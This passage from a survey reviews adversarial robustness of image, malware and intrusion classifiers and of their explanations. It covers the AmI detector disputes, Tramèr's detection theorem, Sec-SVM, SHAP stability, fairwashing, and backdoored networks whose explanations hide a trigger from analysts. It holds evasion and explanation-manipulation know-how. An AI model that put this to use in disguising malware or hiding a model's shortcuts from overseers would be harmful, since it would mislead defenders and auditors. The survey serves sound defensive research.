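AmI detected an average of 94% of adversarial images across seven attacks, with 100 images per attack, and had a false-positive rate of 9.91%. Tao and colleagues also removed the witnesses for one facial feature at a time. They called the detector robust to these removals because detection usually fell by less than five percentage points, but the false-positive rate rose to between 18% and 27%.

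Three months later, Carlini (2019) published *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, whose abstract is the single word "No." In Carlini's tests, AmI detected 0% of attacks that aimed for any wrong label, a lower rate than the 9.9% of natural photos it flags by mistake. These attacks were not designed to evade AmI. Carlini also pointed out that Tao and colleagues had not stated a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may know and change.

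The 0% means that for every photo tested, some altered version got past AmI, not that AmI missed every altered image. This is the appropriate measure because robustness must hold for every allowed change.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, defended the idea behind AmI but found a new problem with the original results. AmI strengthens a witness neuron with value v according to

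v′ = εv + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))) · v

where min and σ are the minimum and standard deviation of the witnesses' values, and ε is 1.15. The smaller β is, the more AmI strengthens the neuron. For a neuron ten standard deviations above the minimum, β = 60 multiplies the value by 1.30 and β = 5 by 2.01. Tao and colleagues reported using β = 60, but Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the published detection rates with it. To match them, they needed a different β for almost every attack:

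| Attack | Published rate | Rate with β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first label as target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next label as target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first label as target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next label as target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender can't choose β this way without knowing which attack is coming.

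Ma and colleagues also objected that Carlini had considered only false negatives (adversarial images that AmI missed). They reproduced the 0% detection rate with β = 60, but with β = 5 AmI detected all of the same images. They gave no false-positive rate for β = 5, so their defence of AmI was impossible to judge.

The missing figures appeared two years later. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, counted how AmI treated altered images at both settings, including those that the original network still labelled correctly:

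| Original network's label | AmI's decision | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Not flagged | 4,241 | 437 |
| Correct | Flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
| Wrong | Not flagged | 3 | 0 |

With β = 5, AmI caught every mislabelled image, but only by flagging almost everything, including 92% of the correctly labelled images, which Ma and Ye define as benign. Those correctly labelled images had all been altered but had failed to fool the network. Natural photos might be flagged somewhat less often, but the paper has no figures for them.

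The setting β affects only the second network, so it can't explain why the table shows the original network mislabelling 13 of 4,264 images in one column and 1,320 of 6,705 in the other. Ma and Ye's 0% detection rate for β = 60 is uninformative because they computed it from only the three images that AmI had already missed.

They found that AmI's results also vary with the operating system and the software framework, though they show this with only a few images. They conclude that evaluations should report false positives as well as false negatives. They criticise the original test for leaving out false positives, but Tao and colleagues had reported them. The later work does not overturn Carlini's conclusion, because nobody has shown a setting at which AmI resists these attacks and still accepts most natural photos.

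### Why a good detector implies a good classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves that detecting an altered input is as hard as labelling it correctly, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the alteration. This result is a general reason to be suspicious of strong detection claims.

Let D be a classifier that may also reject an input as adversarial, and let d be a measure of distance between inputs. D is robust on a natural input x with the correct label y, up to distance e, if two things hold:

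- D labels x itself as y.
- For every input within distance e of x, D answers either y or "reject".

We can build an ordinary classifier C, which must always give a label, from D. C first runs D on its input x̂. If D gives a label, C gives the same one. If D rejects x̂, C searches all inputs within distance e/2 of x̂ for one that D accepts, and gives D's label for that input. If there is none, C guesses.

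**Claim.** If D is robust on x up to distance e, then C labels every input within distance e/2 of x correctly.

**Proof.** Take any x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ e/2. If D accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is within distance e of x. If D rejects x̂, the search will find something, because x itself is within e/2 of x̂ and D accepts it. The search may find a different input x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

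d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e

So D can only answer y or "reject" for x′. Since D accepted x′, its answer is y, and C gives the correct label. ∎

By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. The converse of the theorem is also true. Given a classifier robust up to e/2, we can build a detector robust up to e by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled input within e/2.

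C is too slow to be practical because it may have to search a huge number of inputs, but it needs no more training data than D. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, so a slow but very robust classifier would be about as surprising as a fast one.

This makes it possible to check published claims. Tramèr took 14 detectors and estimated the accuracy each claimed under attack as at least

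1 − (false-positive rate + false-negative rate + ordinary error rate)

and compared it with the accuracy of the best classifiers of the time at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier better than any that existed, in most cases far better. One detector for CIFAR-10 claimed 75% where the best classifier managed 30%. Another, for MNIST, claimed at least 74% against alterations larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. At that distance, an attacker can simply turn one digit into another. Most of the detectors had faced only fixed attacks that took no account of them, and later attacks broke many of them completely.

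Jha and colleagues made one of the two claims that did not exceed the state of the art, for a detector based on attributions. They claimed only 30% on ImageNet, where the best classifier reached 55%. A modest claim passes this check more easily, but it can still be false.

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. A detector can tolerate alterations up to twice as large as a classifier can, which may be valuable. The best detectors with mathematical guarantees come close to this limit. One kept 37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under alterations twice as large as those that left a classifier with 39%. A detector can also be useful against known attacks even if new ones get past it.

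The proof also requires a distance metric, so it doesn't cover every kind of change. Tramèr gives the example of an attacker who places a patch on an image, since the usual measure of a patch's size violates the triangle inequality. Malware is probably another exception. If a malware author can add features to a program but not remove them, the author can turn the original into the altered version but can't reverse the change. C's search around an altered program might then miss the original, or find a program that the author couldn't have produced and that D's guarantee doesn't cover. A malware detector might therefore do better than the theorem suggests, although no experiment described here shows this.

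### What an adaptive evaluation has to report

An adaptive attack takes both the classifier and the detector into account, so it succeeds only if the altered input gets the wrong label and passes the detector. Tramèr recommends reporting the share of inputs for which the system fails, either because it mislabels or rejects the natural input or because some allowed alteration gets a wrong label and passes. This "robust risk with detection" counts false alarms and missed attacks together and allows direct comparison with ordinary robust classifiers. An AUC can't replace this measure, as the 7% detection rate of ML-LOO shows.

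A detection rate means little without a threat model that states which changes the attacker may make, how large they may be, and what the attacker knows about the detector. Thresholds and settings such as β must be the same for all attacks and for natural inputs. An evaluation should also report the attacks' success rate against the classifier alone. Without it, readers can't tell whether a high detection rate comes mostly from altered inputs that never fooled the classifier, as may have happened in CausAdv's test on CIFAR-10.

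A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust, because the attack may have been poor. Carlini urges researchers to find out why attacks fail before they call a defence effective. One successful attack is enough to show that a detector is not robust, but testing a few attacks can't rule out others that would succeed.

For security classifiers, the altered inputs must also be real files or flows that still work. A sound test of Sharma and colleagues' detector would use working malicious traffic, altered by someone who knows both the classifier and the autoencoder. It would count the flows that the classifier labels benign and the autoencoder accepts at a threshold chosen on ordinary benign traffic.

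## Whether explanations predict resistance to evasion

Explanations would be very useful if they showed how hard a classifier is to evade, because they take much less work than testing it with adaptive attacks. Computing attributions can take as little as one gradient per app, while simulating an attack on a nonlinear detector can take thousands. Melis and colleagues make the best case that explanations do show this. They argue that a detector that relies evenly on many features is hard to evade by changing a few, because no small group of features has much influence on the score. Evenly spread attributions should therefore be a sign of robustness.

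### Two measures of evenness

Both measures start from an app's m attributions, sorted by absolute size so that r₁ is the largest. Let F(k) be the share of the total that belongs to the k largest:

F(k) = (|r₁| + … + |rₖ|) / (|r₁| + … + |rₘ|)

The first measure is

E₁ = 2/(m − 1) · (m − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(m))

E₁ is 0 if one feature has all the attribution and 1 if every feature has the same amount. The second measure divides the average size of an attribution by the largest:

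E₂ = (|r₁| + … + |rₘ|) / (m · |r₁|)

It ranges from 1/m to 1.

For the toy app with all three features, Gradient×Input gives attributions of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, which add up to 4.5. The cumulative shares are F(1) = 0.444, F(2) = 0.778 and F(3) = 1, so E₁ = 3 − 2.222 = 0.78. The second measure, E₂, is 4.5 / (3 · 2.0) = 0.75.

### Sec-SVM and its limits on weights

The idea of spreading a detector's reliance over many features is older than these explanations. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied it to Drebin. If an adversary changes K features of an app, turning x into x′, the average drop in a linear score per change is limited:

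(f(x) − f(x′)) / K ≤ (|w₁| + … + |w_K|) / K ≤ |w₁|

Here w₁ is the largest weight in absolute size, w₂ the next largest, and so on. Reducing the largest weight therefore limits the damage any single change can do. Their detector, Sec-SVM, trains like an ordinary support vector machine but puts a lower and an upper limit on every weight:

minimise ½ w·w + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), subject to lower limit ≤ wₖ ≤ upper limit

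The label yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for benign apps, and C determines how heavily training errors count. Since no weight can exceed the limits, the model has to use more features to separate the classes.

Demontis and colleagues simulated an adversary with full knowledge of each detector. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the adversary had to change two features to cut the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60%, and fifteen to do the same to Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM's detection rate on unaltered malware was only slightly lower than the ordinary detector's.

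The limits are also visible in the explanations. For the FakeInstaller app, SEND_SMS received 10.35% of the relevance in a support vector machine with a curved boundary, while the ten most relevant features in Sec-SVM each received between 3.39% and 3.51%.

### The evidence from Android malware

Melis and colleagues trained five detectors: a linear support vector machine, Sec-SVM, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, logistic regression and ridge regression. They used the Drebin dataset, with apps from 2010 to 2012, and Tesseract, with about 117,000 benign and 12,700 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. They chose 1,000 malicious apps at random from each test set, explained the detectors' decisions on them and simulated attacks that could only add features.

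Their measure of an app's robustness is the average of e^(−loss) over attacks of different sizes. It is close to 1 when the detector still confidently recognises the altered app, because the loss is then small. The table shows the Pearson correlation between this measure and E₁, computed from Integrated Gradients.

| Detector | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
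| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| SVM with curved boundary | 0.89 | 0.88 |

All the correlations are positive, and some are strong. The weakest, 0.10, is for ridge regression on Tesseract with E₂. Melis and colleagues describe every result on Tesseract as significant at the 0.01 level, but their table doesn't support this for ridge regression. The published significance levels fit a sample of about 100 apps, the number in the paper's plots, rather than 1,000.

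The plain gradient did not predict robustness. In a linear detector it is the same for every app, so its evenness can't show which apps are easier to disguise. For the detector with a curved boundary, the correlation with E₁ was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract, the newer dataset, where apps with more even gradients were easier to disguise.

Evenness itself probably does not explain the positive correlations in the linear detectors. Adding a given set of benign features lowers the score of every app that lacks them by the same amount, so the number of additions an app can withstand depends mainly on its score before the attack. If apps with even attributions tend to have higher scores, evenness will correlate with robustness, but the score would be the better predictor and is available without computing an explanation.

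Melis and colleagues suggest that designers could use the evenness of explanations to choose the most resistant of several models, which requires comparing detectors rather than apps. They found that detectors with more even explanations also kept higher detection rates under attack. However, they compared only five detectors, and one of them, Sec-SVM, had deliberately been made more even by limits on its weights.

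Two of the paper's examples show how hard such comparisons are. An adversary had to add at least 31 features to a FakeInstaller app to evade Sec-SVM, and 31 to an app from another family, Plankton, to evade the detector with a curved boundary. E₂ was 0.66 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. The cases differ in both app and detector, but they show that no fixed value of E₂ corresponds to 31 additions.

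### Identical explanations of different detectors

The toy detector shows why even a perfect explanation of an app can leave out what matters for evasion. Suppose two detectors have the same bias of −2.0 and the same weights for the three features introduced earlier. Detector A also has a weight of −3.0 for one feature the app lacks. Detector B has a weight of −1.0 for each of three features the app lacks.

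The app scores 2.5 in both A and B. In both, Gradient×Input gives 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 for the features present and zero for those absent, so E₁ is 0.78 and E₂ is 0.75. But one addition lowers A's score to −0.5, while B's score is 1.5 after one addition, 0.5 after two, and negative only after three. A is therefore three times as easy to evade, at least if all additions are equally easy.

| Detector | Absent features | Additions needed |
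|---|---|---|
| Original toy detector | None | Additions can't evade it |
| A | One with weight −3.0 | 1 |
| B | Three with weight −1.0 | 3 |
| C | Two that lower the score by 3.0, but only together | 2 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also give the same result for all four detectors if the baseline is an app with no features. The plain gradient does better because it includes the −3.0 in A and the three values of −1.0 in B, which Gradient×Input removes. But in C, the slopes for the two absent features are both zero, because neither feature has any effect without the other.

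Interventional SHAP with a background of real apps can also reveal absent features. If half of all apps have A's extra feature, its absence receives an attribution of 3.0 · 0.5 = 1.5 towards "malware", but if only 1% have it, the attribution is 0.03. Adding the feature lowers the score by 3.0 in both cases, so an analyst could easily overlook a rare feature that is enough to evade the detector.

A detector with higher evenness can be easier to evade than one with lower evenness. For example, a detector with weights of 4.0, 0.25 and 0.25 and no negative weights has an E₁ of only 0.17 for an app with all three features, yet an adversary cannot lower the app's score by adding features. Another detector has three weights of 1.5 and a weight of −3.0 on a feature the app lacks. Its E₁ for the same kind of app is 1.00, but the adversary can evade it by adding that one feature.

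An explanation describes how a classifier responds to one input, while robustness depends on how it responds to every input that a permitted change could produce. Two classifiers can therefore respond identically to the explained input but differ on the others. Explanations may still correlate with robustness among the detectors people train in practice, as Melis and colleagues found, but the correlation must be checked for each kind of detector and attack.

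### When uneven weights are better

How useful even weights are depends on what the adversary can do. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) explain this in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* with a result from robust optimisation. If the adversary can make only a limited total change but can concentrate it on a few features, the best defence is to penalise the largest weight, which makes the weights more even. If the adversary can instead change every feature by a small amount, the best defence is to penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to zero.

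Three sets of weights with the same sum show the difference. The features in the last column can take any value, not just 0 or 1.

| Weights | Largest drop from removing one feature | Largest drop from changing every feature by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.35 |
| 4.0, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.35 |

Evenness helps against the first adversary but makes no difference against the second. Only reducing the sum limits the second, and the easiest way to do that is often to drop weak features.

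Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained models on inputs with the worst possible small change to every feature. For linear models, they proved under certain assumptions that this training shrinks the weights of weak features more aggressively than ordinary training does. In experiments with image networks and with linear models for two tabular datasets, one of them for spam, the attributions became sparser with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered data. The robust models in these experiments therefore had less even explanations, whereas Sec-SVM's are more even.

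A malware author usually resembles the first adversary more, but greater evenness does not always mean that a detector is harder for such an adversary to evade. Demontis and colleagues tested several linear detectors of malicious PDF files against an adversary who could only increase the counts of certain keywords. One detector had less even weights than an ordinary support vector machine but was harder to evade. They explain that the evenness measure allows for every change, while this adversary could make only some. Melis and colleagues likewise limit their claim to attacks that change a few features, each of which is either present or absent.

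### Robustness and stable explanations

A different approach is to check whether a classifier's explanations stay the same when someone alters the input. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, tested this on small neural networks for phishing websites and network intrusions. They summarise robustness with the Robustness Index:

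RI = (1/ε_max) · ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε

Acc(ε) is the accuracy when an attack may change every feature by up to ε. The features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ε_max is 0.3. The index is therefore the average accuracy over attacks of increasing size.

The phishing network correctly classified 91% of unaltered websites but had an index of only about 0.61 against FGSM, a simple gradient attack. Adding altered examples to its training raised the index to 0.71 but lowered its accuracy on unaltered websites to 89%. The intrusion network's results are probably wrong, because they imply that attacks made it more accurate. After the same training, its index was 0.78 for one attack and 0.92 for another, but its accuracy on unaltered data was 0.73.

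The features with the steepest gradients also tended to have the least stable SHAP values, and Rajhans and Khawarey concluded that robustness and explanations fail together. Part of this correlation follows from how SHAP values are calculated. In a linear model, changing a feature by ε changes its interventional SHAP value by ε times its weight, so the same change in input must shift the SHAP values of features with steeper slopes more.

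Their follow-up gives a more complicated picture. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the previous ones. They added the Explainability Stability Index:

ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) · ∫₀^ε_max D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε

D(ε) is the average absolute change in the SHAP values under an attack of size ε. The table shows the results for phishing and three network datasets. All eight models were at least 96% accurate on unaltered data. The stability figures come from inputs altered by the ZOO attack.

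| Dataset | Model | RI under ZOO | RI under Square Attack | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 |
| | XGBoost | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| | XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.214 |
| | XGBoost | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 |
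| | XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

On three of the four datasets, ZOO almost never fooled XGBoost, but Square Attack found many alterations that fooled the same models. ZOO estimates the slope of the model's output from small changes to the input, and for decision trees that slope is usually zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Square Attack searches at random and needs no slope. Testing with ZOO alone would therefore overstate XGBoost's resistance to evasion.

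Giving ZOO more queries did not help it on the phishing data. XGBoost's index stayed the same when the researchers increased the number of features ZOO examined from 6 to 48, and again when they increased its steps from 20 to 200. Over five repetitions with different random seeds, the gap between the two attacks averaged 0.53 to 0.58 on every dataset.

ZOO's alterations seldom changed XGBoost's labels but still changed its explanations. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar result, with attacks that shifted SHAP values substantially while the area under the ROC curve hardly changed. The paper suggests that drifting explanations could be an early warning of poor robustness. XGBoost fits this idea on the phishing data, where its explanations were less stable than the random forest's and it was easier to fool with Square Attack. On UNSW-NB15, though,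 the random forest had the more stable explanations but was easier to fool. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the ESI and the index under Square Attack is 0.57, which could easily be chance with so few models.

The ESI is also a poor measure for comparing models, because it divides the drift by its own maximum and so reflects only the shape of the curve. If the drift grows in proportion to ε, the ESI is 0.5 whether the SHAP values hardly move or change completely. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge this. When they recalculated the ESI with Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, for example, XGBoost appeared more stable than the random forest (0.176 against 0.093), although its SHAP values had moved about ten times as far. Even the tenfold difference is hard to interpret, because the SHAP values were in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for the random forest.

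*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for connected devices, argues that XGBoost's explanations are less stable than a random forest's. The overlap between the five most important features before and after small alterations, a measure that doesn't depend on units, supports this view. At the smallest alterations, the overlap averaged 0.91 for the random forest and 0.81 for XGBoost.

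The Robustness Index's accuracy depends on the attack used to compute it. A weak attack makes the index too high, as ZOO did. It can also be too low, because the attacks changed each feature independently and may have produced traffic that no real network could carry. Retraining XGBoost on phishing examples altered by Square Attack raised its index under that attack from 0.372 to 0.755, but the index doesn't measure how much of the remaining weakness a real phisher could exploit.

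### Explanations as a training signal

If explanations can reveal fragile features, a developer could try to train a model not to use them. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, did this for image classifiers. After an initial round of training, they used LIME to find features that met any of three criteria:

- The feature has a high attribution, but a second, well-trained network does not treat it as important.
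- The model's output has a steep slope for the feature, again without support from the second network.
- The feature's attribution varies a lot between slightly altered copies of the image.

They masked these features in the training images, penalised large gradients with respect to them, and added FGSM-altered images to the training data. They then repeated the process with new explanations.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 0.01 per pixel rose from 54.3% to 72.6% under FGSM and from 44.1% to 71.4% under PGD, a version of FGSM that takes many small steps. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 42.0%.

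Wang and colleagues' results don't show how much LIME contributed, because training on images altered by FGSM is itself a defence and they compared their method only with an undefended model. The obvious comparison was a model trained on the same altered images without LIME. The second network is also a questionable guide, because it may rely on the same fragile features.

Wang and colleagues did not test their defence with an adaptive attack designed around its weaknesses. They used FGSM and PGD, which both follow the gradient, and their method deliberately makes the gradient smaller. This may make a model more robust, or it may only leave the attack without a direction, as with ZOO and XGBoost. Square Attack could help to distinguish the two. The paper also doesn't give the number or size of PGD's steps, which can matter a great deal. In Rajhans and Khawarey's first study, PGD looked weaker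 than FGSM, but its ten steps of 0.01 could change a feature by at most 0.10, although the test allowed 0.30. In the follow-up, PGD overtook FGSM once the steps were large enough.

Adding a second kind of damage to attacked images should not make them much easier to recognise, but the paper reports such a result without explaining it. Under FGSM with perturbations of up to 0.03, the defended model classified 50.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. It averaged 82.5% on images that also had noise, blur or simulated bad weather.

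Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the size of a successful alteration:

smallest alteration ≥ (score of the correct class − score of the nearest rival) / size of the remaining gradient

The "remaining gradient" leaves out the features that LIME flagged, on the assumption that training has made their slopes small. But a thousand flagged features with slopes of 0.01 can still change the score by 1.0 if each changes by 0.1. The derivation also assumes that the slopes at the original image hold everywhere nearby. That assumption is false for Detector C, where both absent features have a slope of zero but adding them together lowers the score by 3.0. The formula is a rough estimate, so it can't guarantee that smaller alterations will fail.

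### What certified robustness guarantees

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no permitted change to an input can make the classifier mislabel it. Unlike an explanation or a failed attack, it covers changes that nobody has tried.

For a linear detector, the proof only has to check the worst case, in which an adversary who can add up to K features adds the K absent ones with the most negative weights. In detector B, two additions cannot lower the app's score from 2.5 to below 0.5, so B will still classify the app as malware after any two additions. Detector A has no such guarantee even for one. The certificate distinguishes the two detectors, which Gradient×Input could not do, because it accounts for absent features.

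Sec-SVM allows a similar guarantee without looking at individual weights. Melis and colleagues typically limited the weights to between −0.25 and 0.25, so any ten changes can lower a score by at most 2.5, and an app that scores 2.5 still counts as malware after them. But the same limits make it harder for malware to reach a high score, so the guarantee depends on how large the score is compared with the limit.

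Neural networks and tree ensembles are harder to check, because testing every permitted change exactly is usually too slow. Verification methods instead calculate a limit on how far the score could fall. If the score stays above the threshold even at that limit, no permitted change can flip the label. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the true worst case may be milder than the calculated one.

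A robustness certificate can be correct but of little use. A detector that labels every file malicious is perfectly robust under Gimenez and colleagues' definition, so any claim of certified robustness has to include the false-positive rate. A certificate for one app also doesn't cover other apps unless the proof applies to every input that the detector labels malicious.

The changes that a certificate permits matter even more. Certificates usually apply to feature vectors, and they carry over to real apps only if the proof permits everything a real adversary can do. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, 2022) found that retraining Android detectors on altered feature vectors gave little or no protection against apps that someone had really modified. Pierazzi and colleagues used working apps to evade Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin. Because of side-effect features, inserting one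 piece of code can change more features than a guarantee covers, so counting changed features overestimates how much work evasion takes.

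## How explanations can be manipulated or exploited

Some people have a reason to make explanations misleading. A malware author wants analysts to dismiss an alert, and a vendor may not want customers to discover a shortcut in its detector. They can succeed because the labels a classifier gives to real inputs barely constrain what attribution methods measure.

### Same labels, different explanations

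Take two detectors with a single feature x, which lies between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

Two classifiers can give nearly the same scores but very different gradient explanations. Suppose f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) each score an input using one feature, x, and label it malicious if the score is 0.5 or more. Their scores never differ by more than 0.01, so their labels can differ only if x is between 0.49 and 0.51. But the slope of f is always 1, while the slope of g is 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. The slope of g is 11 at x = 0 and about −9 at x = 0.00314, although f and g have practically the same value at both points. A gradient explanation of g could therefore present the feature as strong evidence of malware for one input and as strong evidence against it for a nearly identical one.

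Integrated Gradients passes this test because, with one feature and a baseline of 0, its attribution is g(x) − g(0). With several features, it can still shift credit between them, as it did with the two versions of the curved toy detector. LIME and SHAP often depend on the scores of off-manifold inputs, so two classifiers can agree on every real file and still get different explanations.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that this freedom is almost complete for gradients. When real inputs lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, inside a space of D features, then for any classifier with bounded slopes and any target explanation, there is another classifier that gives the same output for every real input but has gradients close to the target. If the gradients and the target are both scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5,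 the mean squared error between them is at most d/D, which is 0.01 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 features. This is possible because real inputs determine the slopes only along the surface and leave the other directions free. Drebin's features are either 0 or 1, so real apps are isolated points and determine no slopes.

In the paper's simplest example, a bank's loan model has a weight of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1000 · (0.4 · income − taxes) to the score. That term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes. For a man with an income of 1 on the model's scale, gender's share of the Gradient×Input relevance falls from 90% to about 0.1%. The same trick would work with a network detector that records traffic in both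 bytes and kilobytes.

Explanations can differ even without manipulation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP explained them differently even for a case on which they agreed. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) warns that explanations computed with different distance measures may not be interchangeable, even if the classifiers perform equally well. A provider who can choose between equally accurate models can therefore also choose between their explanations.

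### Changing the input, the model or the training data

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) sorts attacks on explanations by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or both. An attack that changes the explanation but not the label makes the analyst misunderstand the decision. Attackers can also change the label while keeping the explanation the same, so the analyst gets no warning that anything is wrong.

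An attacker can manipulate an explanation by changing only the input. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered 100 photos for each of six explanation methods, so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The network's label never changed, and its output typically moved by about 0.001, but the new explanations closely resembled those of unrelated photos. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, cite earlier work that achieved the reverse, in which altered images got a new label but roughly kept their old explanation.

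The bank's loan model is a case where only the model changes and every label stays the same.

An attacker who controls training can change both the label and the explanation. Noppel and colleagues retrained a neural network that uses Drebin's features to react to a hidden marker in an app. The network labelled every marked malicious app benign, and the explanation's top ten features overlapped by 0.999 with a planted list of features common in benign apps. On unmarked apps, the F1 score fell only from 0.679 to 0.672. Precision fell from 0.66 to 0.57, which a team tracking false alarms might have noticed, though precision also varied by about 0.09 between runs.

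Noppel and colleagues trained an image network to change its label for images containing a marker while keeping the explanation close to the original. The marker worked on at least 99.8% of the images. This largely defeated SentiNet, a defence that looks for hidden markers in the part of an image that the explanation highlights. SentiNet's measurements separated marked from unmarked images with at least 97% accuracy for ordinary markers, but at most 66.4% for the disguised ones, where guessing would give 50%. Any detector that looks for unusual explanations likewise depends on nobody having tampered with the model. The researchers see no practical use for this disguise in malware, because a benign label with an explanation full of malicious features would itself look suspicious.

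### Six attacks on security classifiers

In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) tried six published attacks on SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. Their datasets covered phishing websites, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops, and their models were logistic regression, XGBoost and two neural networks. Four of the attacks are meant to hide one chosen feature by changing the model or the data that SHAP uses as background. The other two alter a single input to change its explanation.

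All 134,850 benign websites in the phishing dataset use HTTPS, compared with about half of the phishing sites, so HTTPS is probably a shortcut. An explanation manipulated to hide that feature would make the shortcut harder for a developer to find.

| What the attacker changes | Example | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the model's scores | Phishing, XGBoost | HTTPS fell from second place to last in one version of the attack, but not in two others |
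| How the model treats unrealistic inputs | Fraudulent shops, neural network | A feature for young domains, always third in LIME, left the top five |
| The model's parameters | Intrusions, neural network | The relevance of failed logins in LIME fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and from first place to third |
| SHAP's background data | Intrusions, logistic regression | The importance of failed logins fell by 200% |
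| One input, to mislead SHAP | Malware, logistic regression | Rank correlation with the original explanation was still 0.92 |
| One input, to mislead Integrated Gradients | All four datasets, neural network | 8% of attempts succeeded on fraudulent shops and none elsewhere |

Mia and Pritom call the first four attacks highly effective, which is too strong for some of them. A 200% drop in a feature's importance reverses its sign but not its size, so it misleads an analyst without hiding the feature. With two other types of SHAP explainer, the importance of failed logins stayed stable. Changing the model's parameters also lowered the intrusion detector's F1 score from 82.1 to 76.9, which its owner could notice.

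The attacks on single inputs mostly failed, and some produced impossible values, such as a domain name with a fractional length. By contrast, *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, which introduced the attack on gradient explanations, reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on Drebin malware, according to Mia and Pritom. They had to rebuild the attack without the original code, which may explain part of the difference. The number of features probably matters too, since their datasets had between 8 and 29 after processing, while a photo has thousands of pixels that an attacker can adjust slightly.

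In these tests, people who controlled the model or the background data, such as a vendor or an insider, could distort explanations, but those who could only submit inputs had little success.

### What an honest explanation gives away

An accurate explanation can also help an adversary. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model, find out whether a record was in its training data, or reconstruct a private record.

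A detector is easiest to copy from gradient explanations. If the model is linear, a single gradient reveals nearly the whole detector. For the toy detector with the fourth feature, it would show that a harmless permission has a weight of −3.0, which is useful to someone trying to evade the detector. In one of the reviewed studies, a copy of an image network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned labels. Counterfactuals also make copying easier, because each one shows a point just across the decision boundary.

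The evidence that attackers can use explanations to identify training records is more mixed. One attack measures how far a record is from its counterfactual. It identified 5.13% of the training records in a credit dataset at a false-positive rate of 1%, but did little better than guessing on several other datasets.

An explanation can also disclose the input it explains. With a linear model, anyone who knows a feature's weight and average can work backwards from its interventional Shapley value φᵢ:

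xᵢ = average of xᵢ + φᵢ / wᵢ

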